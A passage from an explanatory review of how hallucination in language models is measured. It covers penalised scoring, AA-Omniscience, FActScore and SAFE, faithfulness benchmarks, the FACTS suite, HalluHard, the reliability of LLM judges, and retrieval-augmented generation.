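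They also want this scoring in the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, rather than in a few extra hallucination tests. They argue that a developer who gains on one hallucination test but loses on dozens of accuracy tests will look worse overall. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini.

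### Objections to the argument

Language models can make confident errors even when they have the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes one scientist with facts that fit both, followed by a final fact that rules one out, and the model has to choose between them. Across eight model configurations, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the answer options were just names. Many of the errors occurred even though the same model gave the deciding facts correctly when asked separately.

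The researchers attribute these errors to strong associations that override the details of the question. In one example, a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These results fit Kim and colleagues' finding that most errors in their re-test were on questions the model could answer correctly under some other phrasing.

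This limits the rare-facts explanation more than it refutes the theory, because Kalai and colleagues allow for other causes of error, including models that represent a problem badly. They found that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. But abstention is unlikely to help much with the car wash question, because a model following a strong association may have no indication that it should abstain.

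A confidence threshold also works only if the model can estimate its own confidence well enough. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. Telling the reinforcement-trained model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident may therefore produce the wrong cut-off.

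The evidence that benchmark incentives cause hallucination is indirect. The survey of benchmarks shows that most reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination results from developers chasing those scores. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA while leaderboards still ranked models mainly by accuracy, so developers can resist the pressure. It seems plausible that better scoring would help, but it's unclear how much.

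There is also no single correct penalty for wrong answers, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong football score. Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold in a general benchmark will be somewhat arbitrary. Their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also leave out hedged answers, and a date that is one day off gets the same mark as one that is a century off.

### AA-Omniscience

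*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test built by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. It also tried them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. As with TruthfulQA, a score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model misleads its users.

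The models have no access to documents or search. Each question follows an instruction to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A second model grades "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model would need to check a table as not attempted.

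With c correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the test reports three main figures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues called the net score the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100 and uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. The instruction requires confidence but doesn't state this threshold, and Kalai and colleagues advise against hidden thresholds of this kind. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure will score lower than it could.

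Two invented models, each given 100 questions, show how far the figures can diverge.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Net score | 20 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 9% |

Model A gives 15 more right answers than Model B, but also 35 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than 15/35, or about 43%, as much harm as a right answer does good. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, B scores 20 points higher.

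### From 2025 to 2026

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first. In the table, "about" marks a figure calculated from the other two in its row.

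| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Launch | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | Launch | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Launch | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Launch | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 67 |

In October 2026, version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy to distinguish current models, and most models score lower on it than on the original. The rise in the top score from 4.8 to 67 therefore probably understates the progress. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the rise. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the average scores on the two groups differed by only 0.2 points.

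Most of the improvement in the leading models seems to come from knowing more answers, rather than from abstaining more often. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong, compared with about 31 for Claude 4.1 Opus at launch. There are far fewer questions that Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, but it still gives a wrong answer to more than half of them instead of abstaining. The two models' hallucination rates aren't strictly comparable because the questions changed, but they provide no evidence that the leading model now abstains more readily.

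### Low hallucination rates with little knowledge

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates in version 1.1, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. Its name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model.

A small model can do well on this measure because the formula counts only wrong answers and abstentions, so a model that always abstains has a rate of zero. In a related example from OpenAI, a small model with no Māori can abstain whenever it gets a question in the language, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate, for each question, whether it can answer correctly.

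A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that most of the answers a user sees are right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates at launch, 26%, but it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 16 right ones. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions would have a rate of 100%. The rate is therefore informative only when read alongside accuracy. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge and a low rate may suit systems that can pass the question to a search tool when the model abstains.

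### Asking the same question again

Jackson and colleagues ran the full test once per model, because the net score had barely changed when they repeated the test ten times for a sample of models. Individual answers can still change from one run to the next even when the total is stable, and a user who asks a single question sees only one of those answers.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked for such changes in chatbots that the public uses. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They assessed the answers for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

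Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. However, chatbots repeatedly presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Clear inconsistencies were rare, though one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate. A daily test of a live product also can't easily separate random variation in the model from changes the company made to the product.

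In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured consistency under more controlled conditions. They tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, some with images, arranged in families of four closely related tasks. Each family started from a prompt that most people could solve but that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. For one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

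The exam compares two ways of scoring four attempts. Pass@4 gives credit if at least one attempt is right, while pass^4 requires all four to be right. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will almost never fail pass@4, but it will satisfy pass^4 only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Across whole families, all five scored 100% on the lenient measure and averaged 85.8% on the strict one. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with 92.4%. The gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models, so some models that could nearly always find the right answer did not give it reliably.

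Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, so the exam is weak evidence about the recall of facts. Its strict measure could be applied to SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience if abstentions were no longer counted as failures. Counting them that way is reasonable for an easy counting task, but when a model is asked four times for an obscure date of birth, four abstentions are better than one right answer and three invented ones.

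## Long answers and answers tied to a source

A model asked for a minor chemist's life story may write a paragraph with twenty claims, some right and some wrong. A single mark for the whole paragraph would hide most of this variation, so researchers usually split a long answer into separate claims, look for evidence on each one, label it as supported or unsupported, and combine the labels into a score.

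### Grading claim by claim

*FActScore* (2023) set the pattern. A language model breaks the answer into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. A second step checks each fact against a chosen knowledge source, originally Wikipedia. The score for an answer y is:

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

A model's overall score is the average of f(y) over the prompts it responds to.

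Suppose a model writes, "Canberra, the capital of Australia, was founded in 1913 and has about two million people." This answer contains three atomic facts. The first two are right, but the city has only about half a million people, so the answer scores 2/3, or 67%. The shorter answer "Canberra is in Australia" scores 100%. Padding also raises the score. If the first answer added that Canberra is a city and that it is in Australia, it would score 4/5, or 80%, despite the same error.

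The formula measures precision, the share of what the model wrote that is right. It ignores recall, the share of what the answer should have contained that the model actually included. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model can raise its score by abstaining often or stating fewer facts. Because the average leaves out unanswered prompts, a model could score very well by writing only about famous people.

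The 2024 paper that introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) added a measure of recall. It sets a target of K supported facts. If an answer contains S supported facts and N unsupported ones, then:

- precision P = S / (S + N)
- recall R = min(S/K, 1)
- combined score F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With a target of 20 supported facts, an answer with 18 supported facts and 2 unsupported ones gets 90% for precision, recall and the combined score. An answer with just two facts, both supported, gets 100% for precision but 10% for recall, for a combined score of 18%. The target is a judgement about how much a reader wants to know, and trivial facts still count towards it.

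*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind claim-by-claim scoring: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The second is the hardest to accept, because it means that in an answer about a medicine, a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong approval year.

### Searching for the evidence

SAFE replaces the fixed knowledge source with Google Search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A model first extracts claims that make sense on their own, so "It was founded in 1913" becomes "Canberra was founded in 1913". For each claim, it writes a search query, gets short snippets of web pages, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

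Because SAFE relies on snippets, it may mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or a footnote, and it may accept a false claim when a snippet is ambiguous. The method works well for facts that encyclopedias cover, but questions about such facts have become too easy. On LongFact, the question set that came with SAFE, models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family have hallucination rates as low as about 1% even without web search.

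### Checking an answer against a supplied text

When the user supplies a document, there are three common ways to check that the answer is faithful to it.

An entailment model is a classifier that predicts whether a source implies a claim, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a document that says only that Canberra is Australia's capital contradicts "The capital is Sydney" and is neutral about "Canberra was founded in 1913". Entailment models take little compute to run, but they can miss evidence spread across a long document.

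Question-based checks turn a claim into a question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", and have a second model answer it from the document alone. If the document's answer is Canberra and the claim has Sydney, the check flags the claim. This shows which detail is wrong, but every step can fail. The question may be badly worded, the second model may misread the document, or the comparison may treat two names for the same thing as different answers.

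An LLM judge receives the document, the request, the answer and grading instructions. It handles paraphrase and long documents better, and most recent benchmarks use one.

These checks need test cases in which faithfulness is difficult. FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark from Salesforce, has about 4,900 questions with three kinds of altered context. For the question about Australia's capital, they would look like this:

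| Context | What the document contains | Faithful response |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Facts about Australia, but not its capital | The document doesn't give the answer |
| Inconsistent | One passage gives Canberra, another Sydney | The passages conflict |
| Counterfactual | A passage that gives Sydney | Sydney |

Leading models of the time often failed, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. The counterfactual part rewards a model for repeating a falsehood, so a high score there shows that the model follows the document but does not measure its truthfulness. A model could also fail this part by answering "The document gives Sydney, but the capital is Canberra", even though most users would prefer that answer.

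HalluLens reuses existing tests of faithfulness to the input, including FaithEval, and adds three tasks that test the model's knowledge. Two use Wikipedia, one with short questions and the other with longer answers. The third uses questions about things that don't exist, which the model should decline to answer. The software generates new questions for each round of testing so that developers can't train on them.

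### The FACTS suite

Skill at recalling facts and skill at sticking to a document can differ within one model. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, therefore combined four tests from Google:

- Parametric: 2,104 closed-book questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, but five open-weight models all failed every question in an initial screening.
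- Search: 1,884 questions that usually take several steps, such as which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. Every model uses the same search engine.
- Grounding: requests for a long answer based only on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens.
- Multimodal: 1,522 questions about images.

Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 of the examples, and the data science platform Kaggle keeps the others private and runs the tests. The overall score is the average of the scores on the four parts. The table shows the top five of the 15 models in December 2025, but with Claude 4.5 Opus, which came sixth, in place of OpenAI's o3.

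| Model | Overall | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

No model reached 70% overall. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on knowledge and search, but about five points lower on keeping to a document, so the overall score would mislead someone choosing a model to summarise contracts.

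The newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported in March 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had taken the lead on Kaggle's leaderboard with 67.7%. It scored 78.9% on the closed-book questions and 85.6% with search, both about two points above Gemini 3 Pro's December results. Its other two scores must therefore have been about nine points lower in total than Gemini 3 Pro's, unless Kaggle had changed its grading since December.

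The grounding test is stricter than FActScore because one ungrounded claim fails the whole answer. If each claim has a 98% chance of being grounded, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims passes 67% of the time. Such strict grading would normally favour very short answers, so the judges also disqualify any answer that doesn't address the request. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the model replies that the company faced challenges. The document supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell.

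On the image questions, an answer must cover the essential facts on a human-written list and contradict nothing. One answer about a mural described all four essential facts correctly but failed because it gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68% against 60%) but avoided contradictions less often (57% against 65%), probably in part because a model that says more has more chances to be wrong.

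The main score for the closed-book part treats an abstention like a wrong answer, a fault that Kalai and colleagues found in most benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-5 by 57.0% to 55.7% on this score. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so o3 gave about one more right answer per hundred questions and about ten more wrong ones.

### HalluHard

Each FACTS question gets a single reply. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test conversations, with 250 opening questions each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model reads the conversation so far and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must support its factual claims with citations in the text, except in the programming conversations.

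The judge then extracts claims together with their sources and searches for evidence in up to five rounds, stopping early if it has enough. Unlike SAFE, it downloads full web pages and PDFs, picks out the most relevant passages (roughly 1,500 words), and decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as hallucinated if either answer is no.

To limit the cost, the researchers scored 100 conversations in each of the three cited domains and up to five claims per reply. For programming, they used all 200 conversations and marked a whole reply as hallucinated if it contained an invented package, import or function. The table shows hallucination rates in percent for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

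| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average rate, but Claude did slightly worse with search in programming, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal cases. The average also mixes two units, since a rate of 29% means 29% of claims in law but 29% of whole replies in programming.

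HalluHard measures whether a reader could rely on the citations, which is a stricter standard than whether the answer is right. It counts a true statement as hallucinated if the model attaches a wrong citation to it or if the source supports only part of it, so a hallucination rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the claims were false. In the legal instructions, a wrong year or page number is enough to fail a citation. Without search, the model has to produce such details from memory, which few people could do.

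The share of hallucinated claims rose over the three turns in the domains with citations. In the research conversations, models later repeated between about 4% and 20% of their incorrect references from the first turn. The share fell in programming, apparently because the conversations began with broad requests and narrowed to a single function or bug.

More reasoning did not consistently reduce errors. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also made more claims and cited more works, so they had more opportunities to make mistakes.

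### Invented citations and real ones that don't fit

A citation can fail because the work doesn't exist, or because a real work doesn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues report the two failures separately for the research questions, as a percentage of claims:

| Model | Work missing or misdescribed | Claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
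| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search removed most of the invented references but reduced unsupported claims much less, especially for GPT-5.2. Unsupported claims are harder for a reader to catch because the link works and the title looks right. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real, but the benchmark's questions are supposed to have answers that don't change over time.

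A model is more likely to have learned a paper's title and authors than its details, because titles and authors appear on many web pages while the details are often only in the full text. The models also couldn't open PDFs from the links their searches returned. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedic sources, so much of Claude's lead may come from choosing sources it could read.

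In a separate test of 350 short questions, models abstained more often when asked about a painting or paper that didn't exist than about a real but obscure one. Bang and colleagues had similarly found in HalluLens that models can often recognise invented names. Fan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to guess about obscure titles because these, unlike invented ones, have left some trace in the training data. If they are right, a test that uses only invented names will make a model look more cautious than it is.

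### How far LLM judges agree with people

All these scores depend on the judge. To check their judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label the claims in ten replies to research questions. There were a little over 120 claims, and labeling them took about ten hours. The table gives the percentage of claims on which each pair agreed.

| Comparison | Does the work exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
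|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| HalluHard's judge with the people | 97.0 | 87.9 |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the people | 98.0 | 84.9 |
| SAFE with the people | 94.0 | 81.8 |

Every judge did well at judging whether the cited work exists. HalluHard's judge came closest to the human labels on whether the work supports the claim, which fits the idea that reading the full text helps. But its lead over SAFE is about seven claims, from ten replies in one domain, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

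Judging a whole answer is harder. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges for the FACTS grounding test with human ratings of 320 answers. People rated about 79% of the answers as grounded, so a judge that passed everything would agree with them about 79% of the time. The two judges they chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, agreed less often, at 76% and 72%. They were chosen for their macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to recognising grounded and ungrounded answers. A judge that passes everything scores badly on this measure.

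The published percentages make it possible to work out the underlying counts, 252 grounded answers and 68 ungrounded ones:

| Judge | Grounded answers passed | Ungrounded answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 249 of 252 | 10 of 68 |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 234 of 252 | 19 of 68 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 |

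Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the judges in the first version of the test, agreed with people most often of these four (81%) but missed 58 of the 68 bad answers. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. GPT-5 passed 88% of the answers with the old prompt and 64% of the same answers with the new one, which Cheng and colleagues describe as slightly modified. Sun found a gap of the same size on TruthfulQA.

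### What judge errors do to a ranking

Let p be the true share of a model's answers that are grounded, a the share of grounded answers that the judge passes, and b the share of ungrounded answers that it passes by mistake. The expected score is:

score = a·p + b·(1 − p)

Averaged over the two FACTS judges, the counts above give an a of about 0.78 and a b of about 0.42. A model with 80% of its answers grounded would then score 71%, and one with 90% would score 74%. The ten-point difference shrinks to less than four points, and the published margins of error are about two points either way. Even a model whose answers were all grounded would score only 78%. These estimates rest on just 68 ungrounded answers and assume the human ratings are correct, and disqualified answers lower the actual scores further. Still, the judges' errors may be a large part of why the leading models' grounding scores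 are only around 70%.

If a judge makes the same errors on every model, the differences between models become harder to see, but their order stays the same. The order can change when a judge is more lenient with some models than with others. Language models tend to favour their own output, so the grounding test averages judges from two companies. For the closed-book questions, Cheng and colleagues use only Gemini 2.5 Pro, having found that a panel of Gemini, o3 and Grok 4 produced the same ranking. This supports using a single judge for short answers with a known reference, where the judge's preferences have little influence, but it is less clear that the rankings would also match for long answers.

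A judge's technical limits can also keep a model out of a ranking. HalluHard has no result for Gemini with web search because its judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search tool returned.

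## Answering from retrieved documents

The name retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). For a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?", the method works as follows:

1. Index: before any question arrives, software splits a collection of documents into short passages. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Lewis and colleagues cut the December 2018 version of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.
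2. Query: a second network turns the question into a vector of the same length.
3. Rank: software looks for the passages whose vectors best match the question's and keeps the top few.
4. Insert: the software joins the passages to the question to form the model's input.
5. Generate: the model writes an answer, one token at a time, as it would for any other input.
6. Cite: in many later systems, the answer also names or quotes the passages that support it.

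BM25, an older ranking method that needs no training, scores passages by the words they share with the question instead of using vectors.

### The original formula

Lewis and colleagues gave the model one passage at a time and combined the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top-ranked passages z

Here x is the question and y is a possible answer. The weight that the ranking gives to passage z is p(z | x), computed as a softmax over the match scores. Each score is the dot product of the question and passage vectors (their matching entries are multiplied and the results added up). The probability that the model writes y after reading the question and passage z is p(y | x, z). For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The formula is approximate because it includes only a few of the 21 million passages.

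Suppose the system finds three passages. One names Canberra as the capital, one describes the parliament in Canberra, and one is a travel guide to Sydney. Their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model answers Canberra with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 after reading each. The total is 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.02, or 68%. If the ranking swapped the weights of the first passage and the travel guide, the total would drop to 44%, even with the same model and passages.

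A second version of the formula takes the weighted sum separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several passages. In one example, the system wrote a quiz clue that named two novels by Ernest Hemingway, and a different passage had the most influence on the start of each title. After the first word of a title, the passages had much less influence, because the model could complete the title from knowledge stored in its parameters.

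RAG was trained on questions and answers, with no labels for the right passage. Training adjusted the question vectors to give more weight to passages that made the right answer more likely. On Natural Questions, RAG matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best closed-book model scored 36.6%, although it had 11 billion parameters and RAG's answer-writer had 400 million. On WebQuestions, the two scored nearly the same. These results are now dated, and many later systems put several passages into one prompt and let the model weigh them.

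### Answers with quoted evidence

Two projects from before ChatGPT trained models to show their evidence. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and save quotations, and it then wrote its answer from those quotations. It learned these commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations. The researchers also had people compare pairs of answers and used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

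*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduces GopherCite, a system built from DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. GopherCite passes the question to Google unchanged, writes several answers from the pages Google returns, and uses a reward model to choose one. During generation, the software restricts quotations to verbatim text from the source. On 115 test questions from Natural Questions, raters judged 80% of the answers both plausible and supported by their quotations, compared with 83.5% for the dataset's own answers and evidence. When GopherCite declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores, about 90% of its remaining answers met the same standard.

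A real quotation can still support a false answer. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative, close to the 21.2% for Gopher without search. The share of true answers fell from 31.0% for Gopher to 22.4% for GopherCite, because Gopher had given more uninformative answers. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, so its answer was faithful to the page but not factual. Menick and colleagues point out that few pages deny that Red Bull makes wings grow, so a system that must quote something has no evidence for the true answer. Articles do debunk the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and GopherCite answered a question about it correctly.

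WebGPT did much better on the same benchmark, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues attribute its truthfulness partly to Bing's filtering and to their instructions to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned, but the models and graders also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the choice of sources mattered. WebGPT still made mistakes of this kind, such as quoting an unreliable source to affirm that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

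### Retrieving only when memory is likely to fail

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested when a model needs retrieved documents. It introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. The advantage of larger models was mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model answered about 15% correctly, and a far larger version of GPT-3 answered only 19% correctly.

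The researchers then gave GPT-3 the top-ranked Wikipedia paragraph for each question. The table shows how its answers changed, as percentages of all questions.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 24 | 10 |
| **Wrong without it** | 17 | 49 |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41% overall, but 10% of the questions were ones the system answered correctly without retrieval and incorrectly with it. If the system had used the correct answer whenever either of its two answers was correct, its accuracy would have been 51%.

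The study's adaptive method retrieves documents only when the subject's popularity, measured by page views, is below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold separately for each type of question, such as birthplaces or film directors. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write its own background passages, scored 46.5%, about 5 points better than any method that treated all questions alike. However, page views are a crude guide to when retrieval is needed, because a famous person can have an obscure birthplace.

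Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained the model itself to judge whether it needed a passage. They added special tokens to its vocabulary for four judgements:

- whether to retrieve
- whether a passage is relevant
- whether the passage supports the sentence the model has just written
- how useful the answer is

GPT-4 labelled several thousand examples of each judgement, and a smaller model learned to imitate the labels. The smaller model then inserted the tokens into 150,000 examples used to train the final model. When the final model calls for retrieval, it writes a candidate sentence from each of several passages. The software ranks the candidates by probability and by the model's own ratings of relevance, support and usefulness.

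On 1,399 PopQA questions about rare subjects, the 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG scored 54.9%. A model of the same size trained on the same questions and answers, but without passages or special tokens, scored 48.7% when given passages at test time. On a set of questions that call for long answers, 67% of Self-RAG's citations supported their claims, compared with 5% for the other model. But the support rating measures faithfulness to the passage, so an answer that repeats a false passage can still get a high rating.

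*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes corrective RAG, in which a separate grader checks the retrieved passages before the model answers. If no passage is clearly good, the system searches the web instead. Otherwise, it removes irrelevant sentences from the good passages and answers from the rest.

### Search in current models

A current search agent runs a loop like WebGPT's, but with a much stronger model. The agent writes a query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers.

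In HalluHard, search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by less, although each model did slightly worse with search in one domain. Newer models may do better. Kim and colleagues' re-test of small models also supports using external sources, at least for correcting confabulations.

Older results show that retrieved documents can make a model worse at questions it already answers well. In 2023, Asai and colleagues tested ChatGPT with a simple system that always added the top passages. Retrieval raised its score on PopQA's questions about rare subjects from 29.3% to 50.8%, but lowered it from 74.3% to 65.7% on TriviaQA's quiz questions and from 70.1% to 54.7% on a set of public health claims. An agent that can ignore a bad result and search again should lose less accuracy, but HalluHard's exceptions suggest that the problem has not disappeared.

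### When the search misses the right passage

The most basic failure is not retrieving a passage that contains the answer. This explains most of the cases in the PopQA study where retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one. The top paragraph contained the right answer for only 14% of those questions, compared with 42% of all questions and 88% of those where retrieval corrected a wrong answer.

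When no retrieved passage contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of Natural Questions items correctly, presumably by using knowledge stored in its parameters or indirect clues in the passages. Retrieving more text helps only up to a point. In tests on three sets of questions, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens made it modestly more likely that the text contained enough information to answer the question. Raising it from 6,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference.

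### When the passage is not enough

A passage can be relevant to a question without being enough to answer it. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definite, plausible answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient with the added detail that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

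Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so software can do it while a system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels of sufficiency matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. A simpler check, whether the reference answer appears in the text, matched on 81%. By Gemini's labels, the documents were sufficient for 77% of questions in FreshQA, which comes with web pages chosen by hand, but only 45% in Musique, whose questions combine two to four facts.

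The table shows how four models from 2024 answered the 115 examples, in percent. The remaining answers were abstentions.

| Model | Sufficient context: right | Sufficient context: wrong | Insufficient context: right | Insufficient context: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 40.4 |
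| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 34.6 |

Better retrieval would remove many errors but not all, since every model made some mistakes even when the context contained the necessary information. When the context was insufficient, three of the four models gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time instead of abstaining. The groups are small, with 63 examples of sufficient context and 52 of insufficient context, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

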